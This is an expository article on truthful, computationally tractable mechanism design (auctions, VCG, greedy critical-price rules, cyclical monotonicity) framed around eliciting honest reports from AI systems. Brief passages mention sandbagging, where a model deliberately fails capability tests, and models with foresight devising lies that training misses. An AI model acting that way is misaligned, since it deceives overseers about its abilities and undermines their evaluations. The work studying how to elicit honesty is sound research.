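# Computational tractability of truthful mechanisms for eliciting honest reports from AI systems

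## What does it mean for honesty to be a dominant strategy, and for a protocol to be tractable?

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that deals with writing rules for self-interested participants who hold private information. A mechanism is a set of such rules that turns the participants' reports into an outcome, such as who gets a painting, and usually into payments as well. A mechanism is truthful if a participant does best by reporting honestly. Economists built most of the classical theory between the 1960s and the 1980s, largely without asking how long the rules would take to carry out. Computer scientists took up that question when auctions and markets moved onto the internet, and their field is called algorithmic mechanism design.

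Researchers have since applied the theory to AI systems. Developers rely on reports from these systems, such as answers to questions, test scores, and descriptions of what a system can do. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) treat an AI system as an agent whose aims and abilities the designer does not know, and they look for rules under which it does best by revealing them. Even where such rules exist, someone has to compute them, and the system needs enough computing power to work out an honest answer.

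### A sealed-bid auction

Anna, Boris and Clara want the same painting. It is worth 60 euros to Anna, 50 to Boris and 20 to Clara, and each knows only their own value. This private value is the bidder's type. Each bidder gives the auctioneer a sealed bid, which is their report. Under the second-price rule, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Each bidder tries to maximize their utility, which is the painting's value to them minus the payment if they win, and zero if they lose.

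If all three bid honestly, Anna wins, pays 50 and gains 10. Any other bid above 50 would also win at a price of 50, because Boris's bid sets the price. Any bid below 50 would lose her the painting and leave her with zero. Boris gets zero with his honest bid. Any other bid below 60 would still lose, and any bid above 60 would win him the painting for 60, which is 10 more than it is worth to him. Clara would lose 40 if she bid above 60.

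The argument holds for any figures. Let p be the highest bid among a bidder's rivals and v her value. Whatever she bids, ties aside, she either wins and pays p, gaining v − p, or loses and gains nothing. Winning is better when v exceeds p, and a bid of v wins in exactly those cases. Conitzer, in the dissertation chapter *Mechanism Design*, observes that an honest bidder therefore does as well as one who has seen every other bid.

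Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, compares this rule with two more obvious ones. If the highest bidder gets the painting for free, everybody exaggerates. If the winner pays her own bid, Anna gains nothing by bidding honestly. She would do better to bid just above Boris's 50, but she doesn't know his figure and has to guess. Under the second-price rule, her bid determines whether she buys but not the price. The same idea of charging each participant for the loss it causes the others gives the much more general Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism.

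The guarantee is a weak inequality, meaning that honesty never does worse than a lie but may do no better. With these rivals, Anna would also have gained 10 by bidding 55 or 500. The theory assumes that a participant with nothing to gain from lying tells the truth.

### Three strengths of honesty

Let t be a participant's type and h(t) the honest action, which is the action the rules prescribe for that type. In the sealed-bid auction, h(t) is a bid of t. Let A be the actions of all the other participants, T their types, and H(T) their honest actions. Let U(t, a, A) be the utility of a participant of type t who takes action a while the others take actions A, where utility is the value of the outcome minus the payment.

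A mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful if honesty is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other participants do:

U(t, h(t), A) ≥ U(t, a, A) for every t, a and A.

It is ex-post truthful if honesty is best whatever the others' types, provided that the others follow their prescribed strategies:

U(t, h(t), H(T)) ≥ U(t, a, H(T)) for every t, a and T.

It is Bayesian truthful if honesty is best on average, given the participant's beliefs about the others' types and given that the others are honest:

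E[U(t, h(t), H(T))] ≥ E[U(t, a, H(T))] for every t and a, where E averages over T.

The dominant-strategy and ex-post conditions are equivalent when every available action is one that some honest type would take, as in the sealed-bid auction, but they can differ in protocols with several rounds. Computer scientists tend to use these two conditions because neither requires assumptions about probabilities. Nisan notes that economists usually work with the Bayesian condition.

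A small variation on the auction shows how much weaker that condition is. Only Anna and Boris bid, and whoever reports the higher value wins and pays half of that report. Anna believes that Boris's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 and that he reports it honestly. If she reports her true value of 60, she wins with probability 0.6 and pays 30, for an average gain of 18. If she reports 40, she wins less often but pays only 20, for an average gain of 16. Reporting 80 also gives her an average gain of 16. In general, a report of r earns her an average of (r/100) × (60 − r/2), which is largest at r = 60.

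So the half-price rule is Bayesian truthful for bidders with these beliefs, but it is not dominant-strategy truthful. If Anna learns that Boris has reported 20, she can report 21 and gain 49.50, whereas honesty would gain her 30. Even if she knows only that his value never exceeds 50, she does better by reporting 50 than by reporting her true value. Bayesian truthfulness holds only if the designer is right about the participants' beliefs, which is a demanding requirement for an AI system, whose beliefs may be as opaque as its aims.

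### The revelation principle

The half-price rule is equivalent to an ordinary pay-your-bid auction in which each bid is automatically halved. In the ordinary auction, with the same beliefs, each bidder's best plan is to bid half of his or her value. Building bidders' best plans into the rules in this way works in general.

Take any mechanism, however elaborate, in which every participant has a dominant strategy h. Build a new one in which participants merely report their types, and in which the operator computes h for each report and carries out the resulting actions in the old mechanism. If the others report R, a participant of type t who reports r receives U(t, h(r), H(R)). But h(r) is just one of the actions open to that participant in the old mechanism, where h(t) was best against anything. Hence

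U(t, h(t), H(R)) ≥ U(t, h(r), H(R)),

and an honest report is best. Outcome and payments are the same as before. Putting averages in place of the utilities gives the Bayesian version.

This is the revelation principle. Theorists concentrate on truthful mechanisms because if no truthful mechanism achieves a goal, no other mechanism can either. The principle preserves one chosen equilibrium (a set of strategies where nobody gains by changing theirs alone), and the new mechanism may have others. The choice of equilibrium can matter. Conitzer's *Mechanism Design* includes a toy pay-your-bid auction with three equilibria, two of which give the item to a bidder at random.

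The proof also ignores the computation and communication the new mechanism requires. The operator must now work out h for the participants, so if h is hard to compute, the new mechanism is hard to run. Participants must also report their whole type, when the old mechanism might have needed only part of it. Nisan points out that mechanisms with several rounds can require much less communication or computation than asking for everything at once. Conitzer goes further in *Mechanism Design*, objecting that the principle assumes participants have unlimited computing power, although in some settings even finding the best reply to known strategies is computationally hard. Conitzer argues that mechanisms that are not truthful deserve consideration again when participants have limited computing power.

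### Honesty without payments

In the auction, the payment made honesty a dominant strategy. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 showed that a designer has few options without payments. Suppose a rule picks one outcome from the participants' rankings without using chance, at least three outcomes can win, and participants may hold any ranking. If ranking honestly is a dominant strategy for everyone, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning it always picks the favourite of one fixed participant.

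In an ordinary vote, honesty is not always a voter's best strategy. Nine voters each name one of three candidates, a, b or c, and ties go to c. Four voters name b and four name c. The ninth likes a best, then b, then c. If she honestly names a, c wins the tie, but if she names b, b wins.

Nisan derives the theorem from an earlier one by Kenneth Arrow about rules that merge individual rankings into a common ranking. The proof turns a voting rule into a ranking rule by moving two candidates to the top of every ballot and ranking whichever one wins above the other. If nobody can manipulate the voting rule and it has no dictator, the ranking rule has three properties: its result matches the voters' ranking when they all agree, its order for any two candidates depends only on how the voters order those two, and it has no dictator. Arrow proved that no ranking rule has all three properties when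 there are three or more candidates.

Relaxing any of these conditions can allow more truthful rules. With two outcomes, majority voting is dominant-strategy truthful. If the outcomes lie along a line and everyone prefers outcomes nearer to a personal favourite, choosing the median favourite is also truthful. Lotteries help little, because Gibbard showed in 1977 that a truthful random rule can only mix rules that depend on a single voter with rules that allow only two winners. Payments help most, because they let participants express how much they prefer one outcome to another and let the designer charge for it.

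### What counts as tractable

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time as a function of the size of the problem, such as the number n of bidders or items. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant multiple of some fixed power of n. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, n² steps for n = 100 take ten microseconds, and 2ⁿ steps take about 40 trillion years. The category is coarse, since an algorithm that takes n²⁰ steps counts as polynomial but is useless in practice. It is still useful for distinguishing running times that grow manageably from those that grow too fast.

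For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems in which a proposed solution is quick to check, even if finding one seems hard. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances may be easy.

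Selling several items at once can be computationally hard. If each bidder makes an offer for one package of items, the auctioneer wants the set of non-overlapping packages whose offers add up to the most, and finding that set is NP-hard. The goal is to maximise social welfare, the sum of the participants' values for the outcome before payments. According to Nisan, this is NP-complete in many applications.

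Besides time, a protocol uses communication, measured by the number of bits participants send. A bidder with a separate value for every package of 30 items has more than a billion numbers to report. An auctioneer might instead ask about selected packages, one at a time, and the resource is then the number of queries. A protocol is tractable in a given resource if its use of that resource grows at most polynomially.

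When the exact optimum takes too long to compute, a fast algorithm may still come close. Its approximation ratio is the best achievable value divided by the value it guarantees in the worst case, so 1 is perfect and larger is worse. Consider an auctioneer who accepts the highest offer, discards every offer that overlaps with it, and repeats. Suppose there are m items (at least two), with an offer of 10 for each item alone and one offer of 11 for all of them together. This method collects 11, while the best total is 10m, so its approximation ratio grows roughly in proportion to the number of items.

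### Reports of preferences and reports of facts

So far, every type has described only preferences. Suppose now that Anna privately knows the painting is a forgery, worth 5 euros to her. She honestly bids 5, and Boris wins with a bid of 50 and pays 20, Clara's bid, for a fake. The second-price rule gave Anna no reason to misstate her value, but it did not reveal the forgery to Boris. Asking her whether the painting is authentic would not help by itself, because she gains and loses nothing by her answer. Conitzer uses a forged painting in *Mechanism Design* to distinguish private information about facts from private information about preferences and then, like most of the literature, deals with preferences.

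The difference between eliciting preferences and eliciting facts matters for AI systems because people mostly want facts from them, such as whether a proof is correct or whether a program has a security flaw. When participants report preferences, they have a stake in the outcome, and a well-chosen price makes honesty in their interest. A participant reporting a fact may have no such stake, or may benefit from lying, so the payment has to depend on something that tracks the truth. It could depend on the event itself, if that is observed later, on other participants' reports about it, or on the verdict of a judge who hears arguments.

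In the framework of Bergemann and colleagues, an AI system's type consists of its preferences, its beliefs and its abilities, meaning the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. They also define "report" broadly, to cover a score on a capability test, a request for approval of an action, an interview or a record of probationary use. A model that deliberately fails a test, which researchers call sandbagging, therefore misreports its type. Lies about ability mostly understate it, because a system can hide a skill it has but cannot fake one it lacks.

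### What takes the place of money

Bergemann and colleagues use a reward schedule in place of payments. The designer commits to a number for each action the system might take, and that number may depend on the system's earlier report. During training, the number can be a reward or score that the designer can raise or lower. In deployment, it can represent a permission, with minus infinity for a forbidden action. The system's total payoff is its own utility plus this number, much as Anna's utility was her value minus a price.

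That sum depends on the substantial assumption that the system's behaviour serves the reward and that a large enough reward outweighs its other aims. Bergemann and colleagues offer several readings of "AI preferences", including a literal one, in which they are whatever training has reinforced, and a metaphorical one, in which they are shorthand for choices consistent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal. For the metaphorical reading, they cite Chen and colleagues (2023), who found that GPT models' choices often pass standard tests of economic consistency, and Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who found that models' choices between pairs of options become more coherent as the models grow. These findings support the idea that models have stable preferences of some kind, but they are weaker evidence that those preferences include a designer's reward, as a truthful mechanism requires.

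Training rewards also differ from money because they change the system that receives them, whereas Boris wants money both before and after the auction. Honesty can therefore be advantageous in two senses. A model may foresee how its report will affect its later treatment and choose accordingly, or training may strengthen honest behaviour because it scores higher, without any foresight by the model. Bergemann and colleagues allow for both, and the same inequalities describe both. But selection without foresight can only weed out lies that occur during training, while a model with foresight may think of others.

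### Three costs

The question whether honesty is tractable has three parts, because three different costs can get out of hand.

One measure of a protocol's tractability is the time and communication needed to turn reports into an outcome and payments. The second-price auction takes a single pass through the bids, while the auction of packages requires solving an NP-hard problem.

Another measure is how much work a participant must do to report honestly. Anna writes down one number that she already knows. A haulage firm bidding for bundles of delivery contracts has to plan its routes for each bundle before it can state an honest value, and route planning is NP-hard in general. An AI system asked whether a long program is secure may have to search the program for a flaw. The revelation principle shifts work from the participants to the operator, so a protocol that requires little work from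 one can require a lot from the other.

The third is the amount of computation the designer needs to find the rules. Vickrey's rule fits in one sentence and works for any number of bidders, but that is unusual. For a single AI agent of unknown type, with finitely many types, signals and actions, Bergemann and colleagues show that a designer who has fixed the desired behaviour can test in polynomial time whether some reward schedule would produce it, by solving a system of linear inequalities. Choosing the best behaviour to aim for is harder, and they give an exact procedure for it but no general polynomial-time algorithm.

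## Why does replacing an exact algorithm with a fast one destroy truthfulness?

The second-price rule makes honesty a dominant strategy in the sale of a single painting. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism does the same for almost any joint decision in which participants can make payments, as long as the operator finds the outcome with the highest social welfare. If finding that outcome takes too long and the operator instead runs a fast approximate algorithm with the VCG payment formula, participants can gain by lying, even when the algorithm comes close to the optimum. A designer can sometimes restore honesty by changing the payments or the algorithm, but this is impossible for some fast algorithms.

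### The VCG mechanism

Take one participant and hold the other reports fixed. For each possible outcome x, let v(x) be the participant's true value, r(x) the value it reports, and S(x) the sum of the values that the others report. The operator chooses the outcome x* that maximises r(x) + S(x), which is the social welfare according to the reports. The participant then pays

P = max S(x) − S(x*),

where max S(x) is the most that the others could have had without this participant. The payment is the loss that the participant causes them. In the auction of the painting, Boris would have had 50 without Anna and nobody else gets anything when she wins, so she pays 50.

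The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy takes a few lines. The participant's utility is

v(x*) − P = v(x*) + S(x*) − max S(x).

The last term does not depend on the participant's report, so the participant wants v(x*) + S(x*) to be as large as possible. The operator maximises r(x) + S(x). If the report is honest, r equals v, so the operator maximises exactly what the participant wants maximised. A lie therefore cannot lead to a better outcome for the participant, whether or not the others are honest.

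An honest participant also never makes a loss, as long as no outcome has a negative value for it. The operator could replace max S(x) with any other amount that does not depend on the participant's own report, and honesty would still be best. Nisan shows that if participants' possible valuations form a connected set, so that one can move from any valuation to any other without a jump, the payments in every truthful mechanism that maximises welfare can differ from VCG payments only by such an amount.

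### Combinatorial auctions

In a combinatorial auction, people can bid on bundles of items. Bundles matter when items are worth more together than apart. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham, in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* (2002), give the example of a pair of shoes. If the seller auctions the left and right shoes separately, two people may end up with one each. Items can also be worth less together, as when someone who wants one ticket to a performance will pay little for a second.

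Finding the best allocation is NP-hard even if every bidder wants only one bundle. A host who wants to invite as many people as possible to a party, without inviting any two who are feuding, faces a version of a well-known NP-hard problem. The host can turn it into an auction by treating each feud as an item and each potential guest as a bidder who offers 1 for the bundle of all that guest's feuds. Two bundles overlap exactly when the two guests are feuding, so the best allocation gives the longest guest list. A fast algorithm for finding the best allocation would therefore also solve the host's problem quickly. Lehmann and colleagues use this construction, with a graph in place of the party.

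They also use it to show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio substantially better than √m for m items, unless every problem in NP has a randomised algorithm that never errs and takes polynomial time on average. Most computer scientists doubt that. The limit is computational and applies even if all bidders are honest. VCG requires somewhat more computation, because to calculate the payments the auctioneer has to solve the problem again for each winner, with that winner left out.

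### A greedy rule with VCG payments

Suppose a seller has two items, a and b. Bidder 1 values the pair at 10 but has no use for either item alone. Bidder 2 wants only a, which it values at 7, and bidder 3 wants only b, which it values at 6. The best allocation gives a to bidder 2 and b to bidder 3, for a total value of 13. Under VCG with an exact algorithm, bidder 2 pays 4, because the other bidders would get a total value of 10 if bidder 2 were absent and get only 6 when it takes part. Bidder 3 pays 3 by the same calculation.

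A greedy auctioneer instead accepts the highest offer first and then any further offers that do not overlap with it. If everyone is honest, bidder 1 wins both items and the total is only 10. The auctioneer then applies the VCG formula, using the greedy rule to compute the outcome without bidder 1. The others would have had 7 + 6 = 13 and now have nothing, so bidder 1 pays 13 for a bundle worth 10 to it. Bidder 1 would have done better to bid 5, because the greedy rule would then have given the items to bidders 2 and 3, and bidder 1 would have paid nothing.

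As in the proof for VCG, bidder 1's utility is v(x*) + S(x*) minus an amount it can't control, whichever algorithm chooses x*. If bidder 1 reports honestly, the greedy rule chooses an outcome for which v + S is 10, although another outcome would give 13. By underbidding, bidder 1 gets the algorithm to choose the better outcome and raises its own utility by 3. Nisan and Ronen (2007), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, point out that under VCG payments a lie benefits a bidder only if it leads the algorithm to a better outcome, judged by that bidder's true values and the others' reports.

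Bidder 1's lie raises welfare from 10 to 13 when bidder 3's value is 6, but bidder 1 has to choose its bid without seeing the others. If bidder 3's value is 1 instead, the best allocation gives both items to bidder 1, who would pay 8 and gain 2 by bidding honestly. If it bids 5, it loses the items and welfare falls from 10 to 8. Bidder 1 should therefore bid below 7 when the other bids are 7 and 6, but above 7 when they are 7 and 1. So it has no dominant strategy, honest or otherwise, and the outcome depends on its guesses about the other bids.

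Ranking the offers differently does not restore truthfulness. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, the auctioneer ranks offers by average price per item, and an honest winner has to pay 11 for an item worth 10.

### Charging the critical value

The auctioneer can keep the greedy rule and restore truthfulness by changing the price. Bidder 1 wins with any bid above 7 and loses with any bid below 7, so the auctioneer charges it this critical value of 7. Bidder 1 then gains 3 by bidding honestly, and it cannot lower the price by bidding less, because the price depends only on the other bids. Bidders 2 and 3 would each have to bid more than 10 to win, and would then pay 10 for items worth 7 and 6 to them. All three therefore do best by bidding honestly, but the total value is still 10 instead of 13.

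The argument is the same as for the second-price auction, with the critical value in place of the highest rival bid. It works for any monotone allocation rule, meaning one where a winning bidder would also have won with a higher bid. Monotonicity guarantees that each bidder has a single critical value. If winners pay their critical value and losers pay nothing, an honest bid wins exactly when winning is worthwhile.

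Nisan shows that both conditions are also necessary when a bidder's private information is a single number and losers pay nothing. Suppose a bid of 50 wins at some price and a bid of 70 loses. A bidder with a value of 50 will bid truthfully only if the price is at most 50, since it could otherwise bid 70 and lose. A bidder with a value of 70 will bid truthfully only if the price is at least 70, since it could otherwise gain by bidding 50. No price satisfies both. Winners must also pay exactly the threshold. If they paid more, a bidder with a value between the threshold and the price would rather bid lower and lose. If they paid less, a bidder with a value between the price and the threshold would rather bid higher and win.

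So no payments can make a rule truthful if it is not monotone. Nisan and Ronen discuss an auction that gives a single item to the second-highest bidder. Boris would win the painting with his honest bid of 50 but lose it if he bid 70. Less artificial algorithms can also fail to be monotone. Randomised rounding, for example, first solves an easier problem in which items can be split into fractions, then randomly chooses an allocation of whole items. Archer, Papadimitriou and colleagues had to devise a special version to make the auction truthful.

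### Bidders who want a single bundle

Lehmann and colleagues study single-minded bidders, who each want one particular bundle and have no use for anything that does not contain it. Both the bundle and its value are private, so a bidder could lie about what it wants as well as what it would pay. *Truthful approximation mechanisms for restricted combinatorial auctions* deals with the case where the auctioneer already knows the bundles. Only the values are then private, so the argument about thresholds applies directly.

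They therefore require a stronger kind of monotonicity: a winner would also have won by offering more money for the same items, or the same money for only some of those items. Asking for a bundle that lacks a needed item is pointless, because the bidder would pay for something useless. Asking for extra items doesn't help either, because the larger bundle's critical value is at least as high. The bidder therefore gains nothing by lying about the bundle, and once the bundle is reported honestly, the best bid is its true value.

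The greedy rule meets this requirement under many rankings, but some rankings give much better allocations than others. Ranking by total price can let an offer for one large bundle displace many smaller offers worth far more in total. Ranking by price per item has the opposite problem, since an offer of 2 for one item can displace an offer of m for all m items. Lehmann and colleagues rank offers by price divided by the square root of the number of items in the bundle, and prove that this gives an approximation ratio of at most √m.

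To follow the proof, write q for the price offered in a bid, s for the number of items it asks for, and g = q/√s for its score. Let G be the bids that the greedy rule accepts and O the bids in the best allocation. Every bid in O is either in G itself or overlaps with a bid in G that has at least as high a score. Because the bids in O do not overlap with one another, a bid in G with s items can account for at most s of them in this way. Hence

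sum of g² over O ≤ sum of s × g² over G = sum of q² over G ≤ (sum of q over G)².

The total value of the best allocation is the sum of g × √s over O. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the sum of g² over O, multiplied by the square root of the number of items sold. The first factor is at most the greedy total, and the second is at most √m.

In the example with two items, bidder 1 wins again because its score of 10/√2, or about 7.07, is higher than bidder 2's score of 7. Bidder 1's critical value is now 7√2, or about 9.90. The best total is 1.3 times the greedy total, which is within the guarantee of √2, or about 1.41.

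No polynomial-time algorithm can do substantially better than √m in the worst case, so requiring truthfulness barely worsens the worst-case guarantee for single-minded bidders. The calculation is also fast, taking on the order of n log n steps to sort n bids and n² steps to find all the payments.

Critical payments can differ from VCG payments even when the greedy rule finds the best allocation. In an example from Lehmann and colleagues, one bidder offers 20 for item a, another offers 15 for item b, and a third offers 20 for both. Ranking by price per item gives a and b to the first two bidders, which is the best allocation. VCG would charge the first bidder 5. The first bidder's critical payment under the greedy rule is zero, because the second bidder's offer for b blocks the third bidder and the first would have won a with any bid.

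It is less clear how often bidders are single-minded in practice. Lehmann and colleagues cite a private report that bidders for timber rights in New Zealand were close to single-minded, because each typically wanted all the sites in one area. That evidence is anecdotal, and many bidders would accept any of several bundles.

### Optimising exactly over fewer outcomes

Another repair keeps the VCG payments and changes the algorithm. Before seeing any reports, the auctioneer fixes a smaller set of outcomes, called the range, and then always chooses the best outcome in it. This mechanism, called maximal-in-range, is dominant-strategy truthful for any kind of valuation because it is the VCG mechanism for a decision with fewer options, so the proof above applies.

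The simplest example is to sell everything as one lot to whoever values the whole lot most. This takes one pass through the bids. Its approximation ratio is at most the number of bidders or the number of items, whichever is smaller, because the best allocation has at most that many winners and none of them values its share more than the highest bidder values the whole lot. In the example with items a and b, bidder 1 would win with its bid of 10 and pay 7.

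A seller with 1,000 items could do better by grouping them into ten lots and optimising over every way of distributing those lots. A standard method does this in about 59,000 steps per bidder. The lots must not depend on the bids, or bidders could lie to influence the grouping. Researchers have since proved limits on how close to the optimum such mechanisms can come.

Nisan and Ronen proved that if a combinatorial auction mechanism uses an approximate algorithm with VCG payments and is truthful, the algorithm must be maximal-in-range, except possibly on a negligible set of reports that involve ties. A maximal-in-range algorithm always chooses the best allocation among those it can ever produce. The greedy rule can produce any allocation given the right bids, so it would have to find the exact optimum to be truthful with VCG payments.

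The hard part of the proof is that a single bidder's lie may not be enough to reach a better outcome. Suppose the algorithm misses y, the best outcome in its range, when bidders report their true values V, but reaches y when they report some other values W. Nisan and Ronen construct a third set of values, Z, which is the same as V except that each bidder attaches an enormous value to any bundle containing its share of y.

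The bidders first switch from W to Z one at a time. The outcome must stay y, because otherwise the bidder who switches would gain by misreporting, either before the switch or after it. The bidders then switch from Z to V in the same way. At each step y is still the best outcome in the range, and the bidder who has just switched could get it by reporting its Z values, so a truthful mechanism must also choose y when that bidder reports honestly. After the last switch the values are V and the outcome is y, which contradicts the starting assumption.

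A restricted range can also waste items. If it leaves out one way of dividing up all the items, and each bidder wants exactly the share it would have received in that division, at least one bidder misses an item that no one else wants. For example, if a and b are sold as one lot and only bidders 2 and 3 take part, bidder 2 gets both items and b goes to waste. Nisan and Ronen call a mechanism "reasonable" if it never denies a bidder an item that no one else wants. Unless P = NP, meaning that every problem in NP has a polynomial-time algorithm, no polynomial-time truthful mechanism with VCG payments is reasonable.

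The consequences are worse when the goal is to keep costs down. Suppose an operator buys links in a network to send a film to several cities, and each link's owner privately knows its cost. Nisan and Ronen show that if a truthful mechanism with VCG payments ever fails to choose the cheapest set of links, the excess cost can be arbitrarily large. Starting from a case in which the mechanism errs, they raise the costs of all links outside the cheapest set, one owner at a time. Truthfulness prevents the algorithm from switching to the cheapest set, since an owner could then have gained by exaggerating its cost. The links it chooses therefore become ever more expensive, while the cheapest set costs the same as before.

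These theorems cover VCG payments and weighted versions of them, in which some participants or outcomes count for more. They do not apply to critical payments because those follow a different formula. Nisan and Ronen left open whether similar results hold for randomised algorithms or for values with an upper limit. They also proposed a "second-chance" mechanism, in which participants can suggest improvements to the algorithm's outcome.

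Whether other payment formulas can be truthful depends on how varied the participants' preferences can be. Nisan presents Kevin Roberts's 1979 theorem that only weighted VCG mechanisms are truthful if at least three outcomes are possible and participants may have any values for them. Preferences in combinatorial auctions are more restricted, since a bidder cares only about its own bundle, and those of single-minded bidders are more restricted still.

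### A test for any allocation rule

There is a general test for whether any payments can make a given rule truthful. With the other participants' reports again held fixed, two reports that lead to the same outcome must cost a participant the same, because otherwise the participant would always submit the cheaper one. A truthful mechanism therefore sets a single price for each outcome, and the rule must give each type the outcome it likes best at those prices.

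Lehmann and colleagues show that no payments can make the greedy rule truthful once a bidder values two different bundles. Suppose the auctioneer ranks offers by price per item, and a rival honestly offers 10 for item a. A second bidder has one value for item b alone and another for a and b together. If those values are 9 and 21, it offers 10.50 per item for the pair and wins both. If they are 1 and 19, it offers only 9.50 per item for the pair, so the rival gets a and the second bidder gets b.

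Let d be the price of both items minus the price of b. The bidder with values of 9 and 21 will report honestly only if d is at most 12, because both items are worth 12 more to it than b alone. The bidder with values of 1 and 19 will report honestly only if d is at least 18. No price list meets both conditions, so no payments can make the rule truthful.

The general test is called cyclical monotonicity. Let f(v) be the outcome that the rule gives to a participant who reports the valuation v. For every finite list of possible valuations v₁, v₂, ..., vₖ, with k at least 2, the rule must satisfy

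v₁(f(v₁)) + v₂(f(v₂)) + ... + vₖ(f(vₖ)) ≥ v₂(f(v₁)) + v₃(f(v₂)) + ... + v₁(f(vₖ)).

If each type in a cycle is given the outcome of the type before it, their total value must not rise. In the example with two bundles, exchanging outcomes raises the total from 21 + 1 = 22 to 19 + 9 = 28, so the rule fails.

Jean-Charles Rochet proved in 1987 that a rule can be truthful with some payments if and only if it passes this test, as Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues recount in *Monotonicity and Implementability*. The proof that a truthful rule passes is simple. Honesty requires that no type prefers the previous type's outcome at that outcome's price. Adding up these conditions around the circle cancels the prices and leaves the inequality.

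For the converse, suppose there are finitely many outcomes. Each honesty condition sets an upper limit on the difference between the prices of two outcomes. We can represent the outcomes as nodes in a directed graph and the limits as edge lengths, which may be negative. Cyclical monotonicity means that no cycle has a negative total length, so the shortest distance from a fixed node to each of the others is well defined. Using these distances as prices satisfies every condition.

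Checking every possible circle is laborious, but sometimes it is enough to check circles of two. When a bidder's type is a single number, this test reduces to the monotonicity condition for critical payments. Michael Saks and Lan Yu proved in 2005 that circles of two also suffice for deterministic rules if there are finitely many outcomes and the set of possible valuations is convex. A set is convex if every average of two valuations in it is also in it. Ashlagi and colleagues showed that convexity is close to essential for randomized rules. If the valuations vary in at least two dimensions and their set is not convex even with its boundary points included, some rule passes the test for every pair but fails for a longer circle. Their result allows rules that sometimes choose no outcome.

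A designer with a complete list of types can run the test with standard shortest-path algorithms in time polynomial in the length of the list. The polynomial-time test by Bergemann and colleagues for a single AI agent also relies on a finite list of types. In a combinatorial auction, the list is usually far too long. Even if a bidder valued each bundle at either 0 or 1, and extra items never reduced the value, ten items would allow more than 2²⁵² different valuations.

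## How much is lost when a mechanism must be both truthful and tractable?

For single-minded bidders, very little is lost, thanks to the greedy rule with critical payments. Most bidders have richer preferences. When these bidders are honest, fast algorithms come within a factor of 2 of the best allocation for several broad classes of preferences. With unlimited computation, the VCG mechanism is truthful and finds the best allocation. But the best deterministic mechanisms that are both truthful and fast have approximation ratios that grow with the number of items. Researchers have proved that this loss is largely unavoidable when the mechanism has limited time, or when it can learn about bidders only through value queries, which ask what a given bundle is worth. They have proved very little for the case where communication is the only limit.

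### The size of the gap

The loss depends on how freely a bidder's values can vary from one bundle to another. Theorists distinguish five classes of valuations, each of which contains the one before it:

- Gross substitutes: when some prices rise, the bidder still wants the items it wanted before whose prices have not changed.
- Submodular: an item adds no more value to a large bundle than to a smaller bundle inside it.
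- XOS: the bidder has several lists that give each item a value, and a bundle is worth its total on whichever list makes that total highest. A firm that will use its purchases for one of several projects might have one list per project.
- Subadditive: two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values.
- General: extra items never reduce a bundle's value, but there is no other restriction. A left and a right shoe can be worth more together than apart.

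The table gives approximation ratios for m items. Ratios that grow with m omit constant factors, and the number beside each formula is its value at m = 1,024, with logarithms to base 2. The second column assumes honest bidders and polynomial communication. The last three columns give the ratios that no deterministic truthful mechanism can substantially beat when limited to polynomially many value queries, polynomial time, or polynomial communication, respectively. An asterisk marks a limit that applies even when bidders are honest.

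| Valuations | Fast algorithm, honest bidders | Best known truthful mechanism | Limit: value queries | Limit: time | Limit: communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross substitutes | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
| Submodular | 1.58 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | 1.23* |
| XOS | 1.58 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10* | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | 1.58* |
| Subadditive | 2 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | √(m/log m) ≈ 10* | √(m/log m) ≈ 10 | 2* |
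| General | √m = 32 | m/log m ≈ 102 | m/log m ≈ 102* | m/log m ≈ 102 | √m = 32* |

Most of these figures come from *Settling the Communication Complexity of VCG-based Mechanisms for all Approximation Guarantees* (Qiu and Weinberg, 2024). Qiu and Weinberg also designed the truthful mechanisms in the third column for every class except gross substitutes, and *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) still lists those mechanisms as the best known. For gross substitutes, bidders can find the exact optimum with polynomial communication, so VCG itself is tractable and nothing is lost.

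With 1,024 items and submodular bidders, a fast algorithm guarantees 63% of the best possible welfare if everyone is honest, while the best truthful mechanism guarantees about 10%. Both figures describe the worst case, and a typical auction may do much better. The value-query column shows a loss from truthfulness only for submodular bidders, because for the larger classes value queries are too weak even when everyone is honest. The limits on time depend on the randomised exponential time hypothesis, the unproven but widely held assumption that even randomised algorithms need exponential time for some problems in NP.

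### The best truthful mechanisms

All the mechanisms in the third column are maximal-in-range. They are hard to design because the range of allocations must contain a good one yet be simple enough to search.

An older mechanism by Dobzinski, Nisan and Schapira shows how this can work for subadditive bidders. It picks the best allocation from a range containing every allocation that gives all the items to one bidder and every allocation that gives each bidder at most one item. This is easy to compute. Suppose there are 1,024 items. In the optimal allocation, at most 32 bidders receive 32 or more items each, so giving everything to the one who values its bundle most yields at least 1/32 of their combined value. Each of the other bidders receives fewer than 32 items, so its favourite item in its bundle is worth at least 1/32 of the bundle. One of these two groups accounts for at least half of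 the total welfare, so the mechanism guarantees at least 1/64 of the optimum. With constants ignored, as in the table, its ratio is √m = 32.

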